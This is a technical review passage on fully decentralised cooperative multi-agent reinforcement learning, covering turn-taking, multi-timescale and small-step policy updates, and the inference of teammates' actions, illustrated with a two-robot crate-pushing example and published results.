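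With these settings, BQL generally did better than the other independent Q-learners, including on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, though not in every run. On a version of the line task where an agent's position sometimes flipped to the opposite side, BQL escaped the easy alternative in more than four of eight runs at each level of randomness. The ordinary learner never escaped, and the hysteretic one escaped once. Both λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 did worse than 0.01, so the gain depended on choosing λ from a narrow range.

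The same two researchers developed I2Q and BQL and ran all these tests. I2Q did poorly in a later comparison with a method that learns one variable for the whole team's influence. Jiang and colleagues' 2024 survey still listed two unsolved problems: how to obtain ideal transitions in random environments, and how much experience most fully decentralised methods need.

A developer who tries the neural version of BQL should also test λ = 1. Any improvement at lower values then comes from the optimism, since nothing else about the learner changes.

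## Limiting how fast teammates' policies change

Agents can limit how fast their policies change, instead of correcting for their teammates' changes, so that each agent's induced dynamics stay constant, or nearly so, for long enough to learn from. They can take turns to learn, learn at different speeds, or all learn at once in small steps. They do not need to see one another's actions, but every agent whose changes cause the non-stationarity must follow the scheme. An agent's own policy is not part of its induced dynamics, so slowing its own learning directly helps only its teammates.

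### Taking turns to learn

If one agent learns while its teammates keep their policies fixed, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. *MA2QL* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact in multi-agent alternate Q-learning. All agents keep acting and recording experience, but only one at a time updates its Q-values. After a set number of updates, it stops and the next agent begins.

Because the agents share a reward, any improvement the learning agent makes also benefits the team. The team's return therefore never falls from one turn to the next. With finitely many states and actions, the process must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy.

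Which equilibrium the team reaches can depend on which robot learns first. Suppose robots A and B again start by pushing with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If A learns first, it stops pushing. B then has a partner that never pushes, so it stops too. The team's return goes from −0.156 to −0.06 and then to 0. If B learns first, it learns to push every time, and A then does the same. The return goes from −0.156 to 0.18 and then to 0.3. The return rises at every turn in both cases, but only the second order leads to the best joint action.

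The learning agent need not finish its task in each turn. The proof allows an error of up to ε in every value, which does no harm if the best action leads the next one by more than 2ε. Su and colleagues show that this many sweeps through the whole table are enough:

t = log( (1 − γ)ε / (2R + 2ε) ) / log γ, where R = r_max / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1,215 sweeps per turn. In a random game with 30 states and three agents, a single sweep was enough. The theorem also assumes that each agent always has exactly one best action. Small random bonuses can ensure this, as in I2Q. Bonuses of at most δ lower the return by at most δ / (1 − γ).

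When the agents learned the same game from samples, alternate Q-learning came close to the optimal return in fewer than 100 learning steps. Independent Q-learning took about 2,000 steps and settled at a lower return. Both methods used the same amount of experience and the same number of updates per agent, since each alternating agent made three times as many updates during its turn.

With neural networks, alternate learning also performed better by the end of training in most tasks, including a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, though independent learners improved faster at first in two of three particle-world tasks. In a simulated hopper with three agents, the team learned a worse policy when turns were too short. Among longer turns, the length affected only the speed of learning.

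To keep the guarantee, an agent must discard its old experience at the start of each turn, because its teammates have changed since it was collected. With n equal turns, it then learns from only 1/n of the data it could have collected. Jiang and colleagues consider this sample-inefficient. The neural version keeps old transitions and gives up the guarantee, so its good results at equal experience do not show how the strict method would perform.

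### Learning in phases

Control theorists had already developed a related scheme that does not require agents to take turns. In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2015) describe agents that need not know that other agents exist. Learning is divided into exploration phases, during which every agent keeps its policy fixed, apart from a constant amount of exploration, and uses its experience only to estimate action values. At the end of a phase, an agent keeps its policy if it is a best response. Otherwise, it keeps its policy with probability λ, known as inertia, and switches with probability 1 − λ.

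Inertia breaks cycles. Suppose A pushes and B waits, apart from exploration. By the end of the phase, each has correctly learned that it should switch actions, so without inertia they would swap roles for ever. With λ = 0.5, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches, after which their actions match and neither has a reason to change again. The chance that they are still mismatched after ten phases is about 0.1%. But they are as likely to end up both waiting as both pushing.

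The proof covers weakly acyclic games, in which agents can reach an equilibrium from any joint policy by switching to best responses one at a time. Games in which all agents share a reward are weakly acyclic. If the agents observe the whole state and the phases are long enough for accurate estimates, their policies converge to an equilibrium with probability one.

In the original scheme, all agents' phases start and end together. Jiang and colleagues describe how Yongacoglu and co-authors later relaxed this by letting each agent choose its own phase lengths, provided they all lie between some minimum T and a fixed multiple of T. With N agents, there are repeated intervals of at least T/N in which no agent changes policy. If T is large enough, the agents have time to learn their best responses during these intervals.

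*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) extends the phases to seek the best joint policy and not just any equilibrium. Each agent occasionally tries a random policy, and does so much less often when the team already seems to be at its best. It judges this by comparing its latest value estimates with those of recent phases. In an idealised version, where agents know whether the joint policy is optimal, the long-run share of time they spend at an optimal one is at least

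1 − Σ_i e_i / ( Σ_i e_i + Π_i (κ_i / m_i) )

Here e_i is the probability that agent i experiments at the optimum, κ_i is the probability that it tries a random policy elsewhere, and m_i is the number of deterministic policies it has. Each robot at the crate has two policies, so with κ = 0.5 and e = 0.001, the share is at least 97%.

But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions in each of ten states, each robot would have 1,024 policies. The same assurance would then require e to be about four in a billion, and the guaranteed chance of both robots drawing the best policy in a given phase would be about one in four million.

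### Learning at different speeds

Simultaneous learning can fail even when a team has only one equilibrium. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this with three agents that estimate an unknown quantity from separate noisy readings. Each agent multiplies its reading by a number K, and the team's answer is the average of the three results. Given the other two agents' numbers, the best K for an agent is

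K_i = 2 − (2/3) · (sum of the other two)

The best value for all three agents is 6/7, or about 0.857. If they all start at 1 and respond perfectly at the same moment, their shared value goes to 0.667, 1.111, 0.519 and 1.309 over the next four rounds, because each agent corrects an error that the other two are also correcting. The error grows by a third every round. If the agents respond one after another, each full round eventually reduces the error to about 54% of what it was.

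Turn-taking wastes the experience of the agents that are waiting, so Nekoei and colleagues let those agents learn slowly. In their multi-timescale method, one agent has a fast learning rate and the others a slow one, and the agents rotate the fast rate every s training steps. A slow rate of zero gives turn-taking, and equal rates give ordinary independent learning. Hysteretic learning also uses two rates, but each agent applies one to good outcomes and the other to bad outcomes.

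They tested the method on 12 tasks with five seeds each. The scores below run from 0 for the lowest return in a task to 1 for the highest.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.464 |
| Q-learning with two rates | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| Independent PPO | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| PPO with two rates | 0.599 | 0.714 |

Part of this gain may come from tuning. The two-rate methods had two learning rates and five switching periods to choose from, while the independent ones had only one rate. A fairer comparison gave Q-learning 50 tuning trials with two rates and 50 without. The two-rate version did better in seven of ten tasks, but if the two versions were equally good, it would still win seven or more 17% of the time.

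The two-rate versions closed 16% to 58% of the gap between independent learning and the best centrally trained method, depending on the environment and the algorithm. The method has no convergence proof, and the agents have to agree on the rates and the rotation in advance.

### Small steps for all agents at once

Without a rotation, agents can still learn simultaneously if their steps are small enough. At the crate, if the robots push with probabilities p and q, the team's return is 0.9pq − 0.3p − 0.3q. When both change their policies, the return changes by

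(0.9q − 0.3) · Δp + (0.9p − 0.3) · Δq + 0.9 · Δp · Δq

Each robot can predict one of the first two terms from its own experience, but neither can predict the last, which arises because both robots change their policies at the same time. Suppose A lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.2 while B raises its own from 0.2 to 0.8. The predicted gains add up to 0.324, but the last term subtracts 0.324, so the team gains nothing. If each robot instead changes its probability by 0.1, the predicted gains add up to 0.054 and the last term subtracts 0.009, so the team improves by 0.045.

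Larger teams need smaller steps because more agents change at once. In the estimation task, three agents can converge simultaneously if each moves less than 86% of the way to its best response, but with ten agents the limit falls to 29%. For n agents the limit is 3 / (n + 0.5), which is roughly inversely proportional to team size.

Independent PPO clips each agent's probability ratio, but the joint policy can still change by much more than any one agent's policy. The probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, so its ratio is the product of the individual ratios. If each of five agents uses a clip of 0.2 and makes its part of a joint action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes 1.2^5, or about 2.49, times as likely. To keep the joint ratio at or below 1.2, each agent's clip would have to be 1.2^(1/5) − 1, or about 0.037.

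| Agents | Joint ratio if every agent reaches 1.2 | Clip that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.018 |
| 27 | 137 | 0.0068 |

These are worst cases, in which all the changes favour the same joint action. An agent's induced dynamics depend only on its teammates' policies, so with five agents the relevant ratio is 1.2^4, or about 2.07.

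Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, provide a theory for this. A trust region is a limit on how far a policy may move in one update. They measure the team's movement, α, by adding up the average total variation distance that each agent's policy moves. For any agent, the return then changes by at least

(1 / (1 − γ)) · [ Σ_j U_j − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ) ]

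where U_j is the predicted gain from agent j's update and ξ is the largest size an advantage can have. Since the penalty depends on the sum of all movements, Sun and colleagues divide a team budget δ equally, so that each of N agents may move by δ/N.

At realistic settings, though, the bound limits how far the return can fall but cannot guarantee that it rises. A policy that moves by a given distance can gain at most 2ξ times that distance, so the predicted gains add up to at most 2ξα. With five agents and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 495 times this maximum. Smaller steps do not help, because both quantities shrink in proportion to α. In the corresponding single-agent theory, the penalty shrinks with α², so a small enough step can guarantee an improvement. The crate's interaction term also shrinks with the square of the step, which suggests that the team bound is looser than it needs to be.

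In StarCraft battles, independent PPO did best with a clip of 0.1 on all four maps in the main comparison. With clips of 0.5 and 1, performance soon plateaued, especially when there were many agents. Sun and colleagues prefer clips of 0.03 to 0.08 for teams of 10 and 27, and found 0.01 too small for teams of 5 and 8. They attribute independent PPO's strong benchmark results to the way clipping limits policy change. The experiments suggest that this limit helps, but a very wide clip can also destabilise a single agent, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from slowing changes in teammates' policies. The agents also shared network parameters, which fully decentralised agents cannot do.

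Clipping does not strictly bound the ratio between new and old action probabilities, because repeated passes over the same data can still push it past the limit. Individual agents' ratios exceeded 1.2 with a clipping parameter of 0.1 and reached 1.6 with a parameter of 0.3. Clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio separately, but it requires every teammate's action probabilities.

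Equal limits may also make inefficient use of the total policy change allowed to the team. At the crate, with A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, steps of 0.1 by both robots raise the return by 0.045, while a step of 0.2 by B alone raises it by 0.084. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) divides a fixed total according to the agents' advantages, and reports faster convergence and better final performance than with equal shares. Li, Wang and colleagues' trust-region decomposition learns to approximate how far the joint policy has moved and sets each agent's limit accordingly. It needs a fully centralised action-value function, so the team must be able to share information in training.

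### Step limits that each agent can apply alone

Decentralised policy optimisation (DPO) breaks a guarantee for the whole team into parts that the agents can optimise separately. Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, have agent i choose the new policy that maximises

L_i / N − M · √D_i − C · D_i

L_i is the gain the agent predicts from its own experience. D_i is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its old and new policies over all states. KL divergence is another measure of the difference between two distributions. The constants are M = 2A_max / (1 − γ) and C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest absolute value of an advantage. The sum of these expressions over all agents is a lower bound on the team's improvement. An agent can always make its expression 0 by keeping its policy unchanged, so if every agent maximises its own expression, the team's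 return cannot fall.

If applied exactly as stated, however, the method never learns. The predicted gain L_i is at most M times the total variation distance the policy moves, and that distance is at most √D_i. The first penalty alone therefore cancels any possible gain, so the best choice is always to keep the old policy, and the return does not fall simply because the policy never changes. Su and Lu say only that the large constants would make the steps small. In *The Study of Policy Optimization Algorithms in Cooperative MARL*, Su later cites trivial updates, attributed to estimation errors, as a reason for developing a successor.

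The practical version replaces both constants with adjustable coefficients and the largest divergence with the average one. It also uses the agent's observation history in place of the state. To keep the size of each update near a target divergence, the coefficients double if an update moves the policy by more than 1.5 times the target and halve if it moves the policy by less than the target divided by 1.5. Su and Lu acknowledge that this version may lose the guarantee.

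The DPO experiments used a target of 0.001 for simulated robots, 0.01 in a particle world and 0.02 in StarCraft. In a random game with six agents, 0.1 worked well, smaller targets gave lower returns and a target of 1 made the return fluctuate. DPO outperformed independent PPO in most tasks, though it sometimes learned more slowly at first and stayed well below the optimum in the random game. The published version, *A Fully Decentralized Surrogate for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2024), adds independent Q-learning to the comparison, and DPO again did best in most tasks.

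The successor, TVPO, uses total variation distance. Su and Lu (2025), in *f-Divergence Policy Optimization in Fully Decentralized Cooperative MARL*, derive it from a general family of such penalties. In each state, agent i maximises

Σ_a π(a | s) · Q_i(s, a) − ω · TV( π, π_old )

With a suitable ω, the team's return improves monotonically and converges, though not necessarily to the best possible value.

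The crate example shows why ω matters. Both the gain and the penalty are proportional to the distance a robot moves, so each robot either switches completely to its better action or doesn't move. Starting from 0.8 and 0.2, A would gain 0.12 per unit of movement and B 0.42. With ω = 0.1, both switch completely, the return falls to −0.3, and they keep swapping roles forever. With ω = 0.3, only B moves, and A follows at the next update, so both end up pushing. With ω = 0.5, neither moves.

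As in DPO, the practical algorithm replaces the constant with an adaptive coefficient because a large ω slows learning. Su and Lu report that TVPO outperformed the leading fully decentralised methods on three benchmarks.

### What slower change costs

*Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) warns that small updates make convergence much slower, especially in fully decentralised learning. For example, doubling an action's probability takes at least 103 updates with the strict clip for 27 agents, compared with four with a clip of 0.2.

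These methods also require some agreement between agents. Turn-taking and rotating learning rates need a common clock or step count, which agents from different companies may not have. Simultaneous small steps require less agreement, mainly a common rule and an estimate of the team's size. None of these methods can slow changes in the behaviour of a person, or of a robot whose owner does not cooperate.

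Slower change also doesn't remove relative overgeneralisation, so two robots that have both learned to wait at the crate will keep waiting. Of the methods here, only the phases with random experiments are designed to escape such an equilibrium, and they become impractical as the number of states grows.

### Choosing a schedule and a step size

If the agents can follow a rotation, turn-taking is the best starting point because its guarantee is the easiest to understand. Each turn should last about as long as the value estimates take to settle in the freeze test. In the crate example, with a partner at p = 0.2, a robot needs about 25 tries of each action before the true difference of 0.12 is twice its standard error. If it tries one of the actions on only one trial in ten, a turn should last about 250 trials. The developer can also test turns half and twice as long, and repeat the run with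 different turn orders and starting policies, because both can determine which equilibrium the team reaches.

If agents learn too slowly by taking turns, the waiting agents can also learn, at, say, a tenth of the active agent's rate. Nekoei and colleagues tried switching periods from 1 to 10,000 steps, and the choice made little difference on most tasks.

If rotation isn't possible, all agents can use small steps. The clipping calculation gives a cautious lower end for the range of clip values to search, and 0.1 is a reasonable upper end. For ten agents, that means trying values such as 0.018, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. Logging the actual probability ratios lets the developer end the passes over a batch early if the ratios move too far from 1. If the return fluctuates while all agents are learning but settles in the freeze test, the steps are probably too large. If it rises steadily but slowly,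 larger steps are worth trying.

Every candidate method should receive the same amount of experience and the same number of tuning trials. The comparison should include independent learners that all use one lower learning rate, since that also slows the drift. If the lower rate works as well as a rotation or a special penalty, the more complicated scheme is unnecessary.

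## Inferring the actions teammates took

An agent may be able to infer its teammates' actions even if it can't slow their learning or receive reports of what they did, because their actions affect what it observes next. Action inference means estimating these actions from the agent's own action and its observations before and after the step. If the estimates are good, the agent can learn a value for each joint action, and those values depend less on the teammates' current policies than values for its own actions alone would.

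Inferring teammates' actions is an inverse problem because the agent has to reason back from an outcome to the joint action that produced it. Several joint actions can lead to the same outcome, so the agent can usually infer only how probable each one is.

### Reasoning back from the crate

Now suppose that the penalties in the crate example are right on average but too noisy to reveal the partner's action on any one trial, so the robot has to infer that action from whether the crate moved.

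Bayes' rule combines how likely the teammates' actions were beforehand with how well they explain the outcome:

P(a_-i | s, a_i, s′) = P(s′ | s, a_i, a_-i) · π_-i(a_-i | s) / P_i(s′ | s, a_i)

The denominator is the agent's induced transition probability. Boutilier (2013) uses this rule in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* for agents that know how a game works and see its outcomes but not one another's actions.

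Suppose the partner pushes with probability 0.8. If the robot pushes and the crate stays put, either the partner pushed and the crate stuck, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or the partner waited, with probability 0.2. The chance that the partner pushed is therefore 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29. If the crate moves, the partner must have pushed. If the robot waits, the crate stays put whatever the partner does, so the robot learns nothing about the partner's action.

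| Robot's action | Crate | Chance that the partner pushed, if p = 0.8 | The same, if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Moves | 1 | 1 |
| Push | Stays | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Wait | Stays | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When the crate moves, the correct inference about the partner's action is the same for any partner. In the other two rows, it depends on the partner's current policy, so it changes during training. Action inference therefore removes non-stationarity only to the extent that actions can be determined from outcomes.

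The robot also needs to estimate p, which it can do from the inferred actions. Boutilier's agents add each inferred probability to a running count, as if they had observed that fraction of an action. Suppose the robot believes that p is 0.2 when it is really 0.8. Over many pushes, the crate moves 72% of the time and the inferred probabilities average 0.73, so a single pass corrects most of the error. When the robot waits, the probability it infers is just its existing belief. Counting these trials makes a wrong belief harder to shift, so the robot should leave them out.

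An agent that uses its current belief about a teammate to infer the teammate's action may fail to correct that belief. In one of Boutilier's games, two agents each try to go left or right, each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and they earn a reward if they end up on the same side. If they begin on opposite sides and every attempt succeeds, they never coordinate, because their beliefs never return to the even balance at which they would choose at random. Only an accidental failure can change this, so the agents coordinated faster when their actions failed more often. When Boutilier left out the prior belief and used only how likely each action made the outcome, the beliefs balanced again after two rounds, which gave the agents more chances to coordinate. In the crate example, leaving out the prior amounts to assuming p = 0.5, and the estimate after a failed push falls from 0.29 to 0.09.

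### What an outcome can reveal

An agent's own actions partly determine whether it can identify its teammates' actions. A robot that has learned to wait can't tell whether its partner has improved unless it occasionally pushes. Each of these exploratory pushes carries a penalty of 0.3 if the partner waits.

The joint actions must also have different observable effects. Suppose robot A has two partners, B and C, and the crate moves with probability 0.9 if A pushes and at least one of them helps. When the crate moves, A can infer that at least one partner helped, but not whether it was B, C or both.

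*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) gives a formal test for this, a condition from game theory called pairwise full rank. The paper applies it to two players whose deviations may look alike. The test uses a matrix with one row for each action of each player and one column for each outcome. Each row contains the outcome probabilities when that player takes that action and everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. If the players have m and n actions, the matrix must have m + n − 1 linearly independent rows. B and C have two actions each, so they need three. But if the crate either moves or stays, the matrix has only two columns, so it can't have more than two independent rows. A would need to observe at least one further outcome, such as the crate veering to one side when only B helps.

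A shared outcome also links the estimates for different teammates. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, raises the question of whether the modelled agents choose their actions independently. Even if B and C do, A should not always treat its estimates of their actions as independent. If B and C each push half the time and the crate moves, each has a 2/3 chance of having pushed. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a 1/9 chance that neither pushed, but the crate moved, so at least one of them must have. A network that gives one probability per teammate makes this mistake. Avoiding it requires a probability for each combination of actions.

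Teammates' actions are harder to infer when other things can also cause movement. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, study models that try to recover actions from pairs of video frames. They show that information about the action can be lost at two points. Different physical changes can look the same on camera, and different combinations of actions and outside disturbances can cause the same physical change. If the warehouse floor sometimes tilts enough to move the crate, even a moving crate does not prove that the partner pushed it.

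### Where the labels come from

In most realistic tasks, nobody can write down the outcome probabilities, so a neural network has to learn from examples to infer the action an agent took between two successive states. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls this inverse dynamics. Training such a network usually requires examples with known actions.

A simulator is the easiest source of labelled data, since it records every agent's action. However, the network also learns how often teammates chose each action in the training data. If the partner pushed half the time in the simulator, the network will estimate the probability that the partner pushed as 0.09 after the agent's own push fails and 0.5 after the agent waits. If the partner now pushes with probability p = 0.8, the correct values are 0.29 and 0.8. Labelled data from later in training can correct this, but only if someone can still collect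 it.

An agent also knows its own actions. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) describes an agent that explores, trains an inverse dynamics model on its own movements, and uses the model to infer a demonstrator's actions. An agent could label its teammates' actions this way if their bodies resembled its own and it could see them move, so the method would not work for a robot that sees only the crate.

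Without action labels, a model may still be able to sort transitions by the hidden action behind them. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) proves that this is possible if the demonstrators have sufficiently different policies, the demonstrator of each recording is known, and the demonstrators differ only in how they choose actions. The model then recovers the actions but not their labels, which a few labelled examples can supply. A learning teammate fits these assumptions poorly because its policy can change within one recording.

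When other things in the scene move, labels help more if the model uses them from the start. Nam and colleagues learn a summary of everything that changed, then use 32 labelled trajectories to translate it into actions. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) instead uses the available labels while learning the summary. This raised the normalised score to 0.44, whereas an improved model without early labels did only slightly better than imitating the labelled examples.

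### Learning from one's own next observation

An agent needs no labels if it doesn't have to identify its teammates' actions. In *Fact-based Agent modeling for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zheng and Wang (2023) use a recurrent network to compress the agent's own observations, actions and rewards into five numbers, z. A second network predicts the agent's next observation and reward from its current observation, its action and z, and the actual observation and reward serve as the training signal. Whatever z adds to the prediction should largely concern the teammates, since the second network already has the agent's own action.

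The actor and critic both receive z, and the agents learn with PPO. No agent needs another's data, even in training, and the model's size does not depend on the number of teammates. But nothing ensures that z separates the teammates' influence from other hidden facts about the environment.

Fang and colleagues' method made small gains in a task where five agents had to cover five landmarks. Over 100 test episodes, its average return was −25.5, compared with −26.1 for MAPPO and −26.2 for IPPO, each with a spread of about 8. Its agents covered 4.45 landmarks on average, slightly fewer than the 4.57 and 4.56 of the other two methods, although the paper describes it as the best on all four measures. The method did better in a chase with seven predators and three prey, where it had the highest average return over five seeds.

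Two methods that learn from teammates' data did much worse in the landmark task, with returns of about −35. Both used a different learning algorithm, A2C, and plain independent A2C scored −34.6, so the comparison does not show that predicting one's own observations works better than predicting teammates' actions.

Predicting both rewards and observations worked best in the predator–prey task. Predicting only rewards led to faster learning early on, while predicting only observations gave better results later.

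### Using the estimates in an actor or critic

An explicit inference network takes the observations before and after a step and the agent's own action, and outputs a probability for each action of each teammate. Without the agent's own action, these probabilities can be wrong. For example, if the robot pushes half the time, p = 0.8, and the network's only input is that the crate stayed, its best estimate of the probability that the teammate pushed is 0.69. The correct probability is 0.29 when the robot pushed and 0.8 when it waited.

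The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the action a teammate took. The developer should test the network on new transitions from the current team and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing each teammate's most common action. With p = 0.8, always guessing "push" is right 80% of the time. Inference from the crate is right 92% of the time when the robot pushes, but still 80% when it waits.

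If the critic receives the estimates of teammates' actions, it can learn joint values from stored transitions, which already include the outcomes. The agent then needs the inference network only during training. If the actor receives the estimates, the agent also needs the network after training, and the actor can use only estimates of earlier actions because it must act before the outcome occurs.

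Suppose the critic is a table of joint values, and the robot labels each trial with the partner's more likely action. With p = 0.8, it labels every successful push as a joint push and every failed one as a push alone. Pushing together then appears to be worth 0.4 instead of 0.3, because the average leaves out the joint pushes that failed. Pushing alone appears to be worth −0.39 instead of −0.3. With p = 0.2, pushing alone would appear to be worth −0.31, so the estimate again depends on the partner's policy when it should be fixed. Weighting each trial by the inferred probabilities, with p = 0.8, lowers the estimate for pushing together to 0.32 but leaves the estimate for pushing alone at −0.39.

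An agent is also more likely to make at least one error in a larger team. If it infers each of four teammates' actions correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time.

A network that trains on its own guesses can make the problem worse. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference*, Corder, Vindiola and Decker (2019) extended MADDPG, the method with a central critic for each agent, to teams that lose contact after training. To fill in the observations of teammates that were out of range, they trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell it from real data. Each agent then used approximate copies of its teammates' policies to infer their actions from those observations.

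Compared with MADDPG agents that treated missing observations as random noise, the team's reward over 30 seeds was significantly higher in a deception task, slightly higher in cooperative navigation and slightly lower in a predator–prey task. Corder and colleagues attribute the lower predator–prey reward to the network's lack of memory, explaining that it filled in each step separately and so struggled with teammates whose positions were always changing.

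They also changed the environment's dynamics after central training and tested which parts of the system should keep learning. When both the policies and the generative network learned from filled-in observations, reward fell more sharply than when neither did. The policies acted on the network's guesses, so they produced the data the network learned from next. Updating only one of the two was better. This is a good reason to keep an inference network fixed while the policies learn, and to retrain it only on real labels.

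### Last step's action is not the current one

When an outcome reveals a teammate's action, the teammate is already choosing its next one. If the crate partner draws its action independently each time with p = 0.8, knowing its last action does not help a robot that already knows p.

Inferring a teammate's last action is useful when its next action depends on what it did before. Suppose the partner repeats its previous action 90% of the time. If the crate moves, the partner must have pushed, so the chance of another push is 0.9 and the robot pushes too. If the crate then stays, the chance that the partner pushed is 0.47, and the chance that it will push next is 0.48. This is still above the break-even point of 1/3, so the robot should try again. After a second failure, the chance of a push next time is only 0.17, and the robot should wait. While it waits, it gets no new evidence, but the estimated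 chance of a push drifts back towards 0.5 and passes 1/3 after four trials. Without an estimate of the partner's last action, the robot would have to act the same way in all these situations.

### A test in predator–prey

In *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a pre-trained action-inference network to MADDPG. They tested it in a game where three predators chase a faster prey around two obstacles. Each agent can stand still or push itself in one of four directions.

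The inference network compares an agent's last two observations to estimate every agent's previous action, including the agent's own. A single large network for each agent would become computationally demanding as the team grew, so Walden and colleagues divide the observations by agent and use small modules, one for each pairing of observer type and observed type. Each module receives the relevant measurements from both observations, the differences between them, and information about the observer and its surroundings. It is trained on games in which all agents act at random, by minimising the squared error between its output and the true action, and is then kept fixed.

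The paper is inconsistent about which component uses the estimated actions. In the introduction, they are an input to the critic during training, but in the method section, pseudocode and discussion, they are an input to the actor. In the pseudocode, which is the most detailed account, the critic still receives the full state and every agent's true actions. If the pseudocode is correct, the experiment tests whether inferring teammates' actions helps actors during or after centralised training, but not whether it can replace shared information.

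To make the comparison fair, the researchers first trained predators and prey together with ordinary MADDPG, then froze the prey and trained new predators against it. Because the prey's policy was fixed, any remaining non-stationarity came from the other predators.

There were three arms: plain MADDPG, MADDPG with action inference, and MADDPG with a replay buffer that favoured recent experience. In the third arm, the chance of drawing the k-th most recent transition was

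P(k) = (1 − p_g)^(k−1) · p_g, with p_g = 0.00001

Walden and colleagues call this importance sampling, but it doesn't reweight old transitions to account for changes in teammates' policies. The preference for recent data was mild at first. After 3,600 episodes of 25 steps, the newest transition was about 2.5 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest. Once the buffer was full, at 750,000 transitions, the newest was about 1,800 times as likely to be drawn, and half of all draws came from the latest 2,800 episodes.

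Agents in every arm acted at random for the first 2,000 episodes. After that, the predators with action inference improved fastest and most steadily, and reached the highest reward in a single episode. The recency-weighted arm performed much like plain MADDPG early on, as its mild weighting would suggest, but later overtook it and at times seemed to overtake action inference too.

This is weak evidence, because each arm had only one training run on one task, and the comparison focused on early learning. Walden and colleagues argue that the ranking by highest reward so far was too stable to be random, but this kind of ranking is stable even by chance, because a record stands until a higher reward beats it. If three equally good methods produced independent rewards without ties, the leader after 5,000 episodes would still lead after 10,000 with probability 2/3. Training each arm with several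 seeds would be a better test.

The researchers also don't report how often the network inferred actions correctly, and the game's physics gives reason to doubt that it could. An action changes an agent's velocity, but the source code in PettingZoo, the library that supplies the game, shows that predators observe the prey's velocity and not one another's. PettingZoo's *Release Notes* record a change that makes the simulator update positions before velocities. Walden and colleagues name version 3 of the game, which probably includes this change. When positions update first, a teammate's latest push doesn't affect its position until one step later, so two successive observations can reveal the prey's last action but not a teammate's. After training on random play, the network could then do no better than give each of a teammate's five actions a probability of 20%.

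If velocities are updated before positions, as in OpenRL's copy of the physics, the push shows up immediately but is mixed with the teammate's momentum. Suppose agents lose a quarter of their speed at each step and a push adds 0.3. A teammate moving right at 0.3 may have pushed right from rest, or it may have slowed from 0.4 without pushing.

The inference network also gives the actor indirect access to the previous observation, which an ordinary MADDPG actor lacks. A useful control would give the actor the current and previous observations without the network. If this actor performed equally well, the benefit would come from memory and not from inferring actions.

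### Predicting what a teammate is about to do

AIM avoids the delay by predicting teammates' current actions from the agent's observations so far. *Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) has each agent reconstruct a teammate's decision in three parts, called portraits.

- The perception portrait estimates what the teammate can see. The agent recalculates the positions it observes as if it stood where the teammate is, keeps only what both of them could observe, and passes the result through a recurrent network that remembers earlier steps.
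- The belief portrait is a learned summary of what the teammate is likely to base its decision on. The agent forms it from its own history and the teammate's identity. Training makes the summary informative about the teammate's action and discourages it from changing abruptly between steps.
- The action portrait predicts the teammate's action from the other two. Its training loss is the cross-entropy against the true action.

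Wu and colleagues use the action portrait only to train the perception and belief portraits, because they consider single-step predictions too unreliable under partial observability to guide the agent's decision. The agent receives belief portraits instead. A filter selects a fixed number of teammates whose perception portraits it scores as accurate. An attention mechanism then weights those teammates' belief portraits by relevance, and the agent combines the result with its own history to estimate its action values.

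The agents train with QMIX, and the loss requires teammates' true actions, so AIM needs centralised training. After training, each agent uses only its own observations.

Wu and colleagues tested AIM on six maps in the original StarCraft benchmark, six tasks in a more random version, three particle-world tasks and a football game, with five seeds each. It had the best or nearly the best results in most of them. On several hard StarCraft maps, it beat methods whose agents could exchange messages. The table shows win rates in per cent on four maps and compares two ways of forming the belief portrait.

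| StarCraft map | AIM, beliefs from the agent's own viewpoint | AIM, beliefs from the teammate's viewpoint | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 94.0 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| 3M_vs_2z5m | 93.3 | 84.4 | 32.3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 67.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 58.7 | 50.4 | 0.0 |

Forming beliefs from the agent's own viewpoint added 5 to 14 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the reconstructed perceptions, which carry over into any beliefs based on them.

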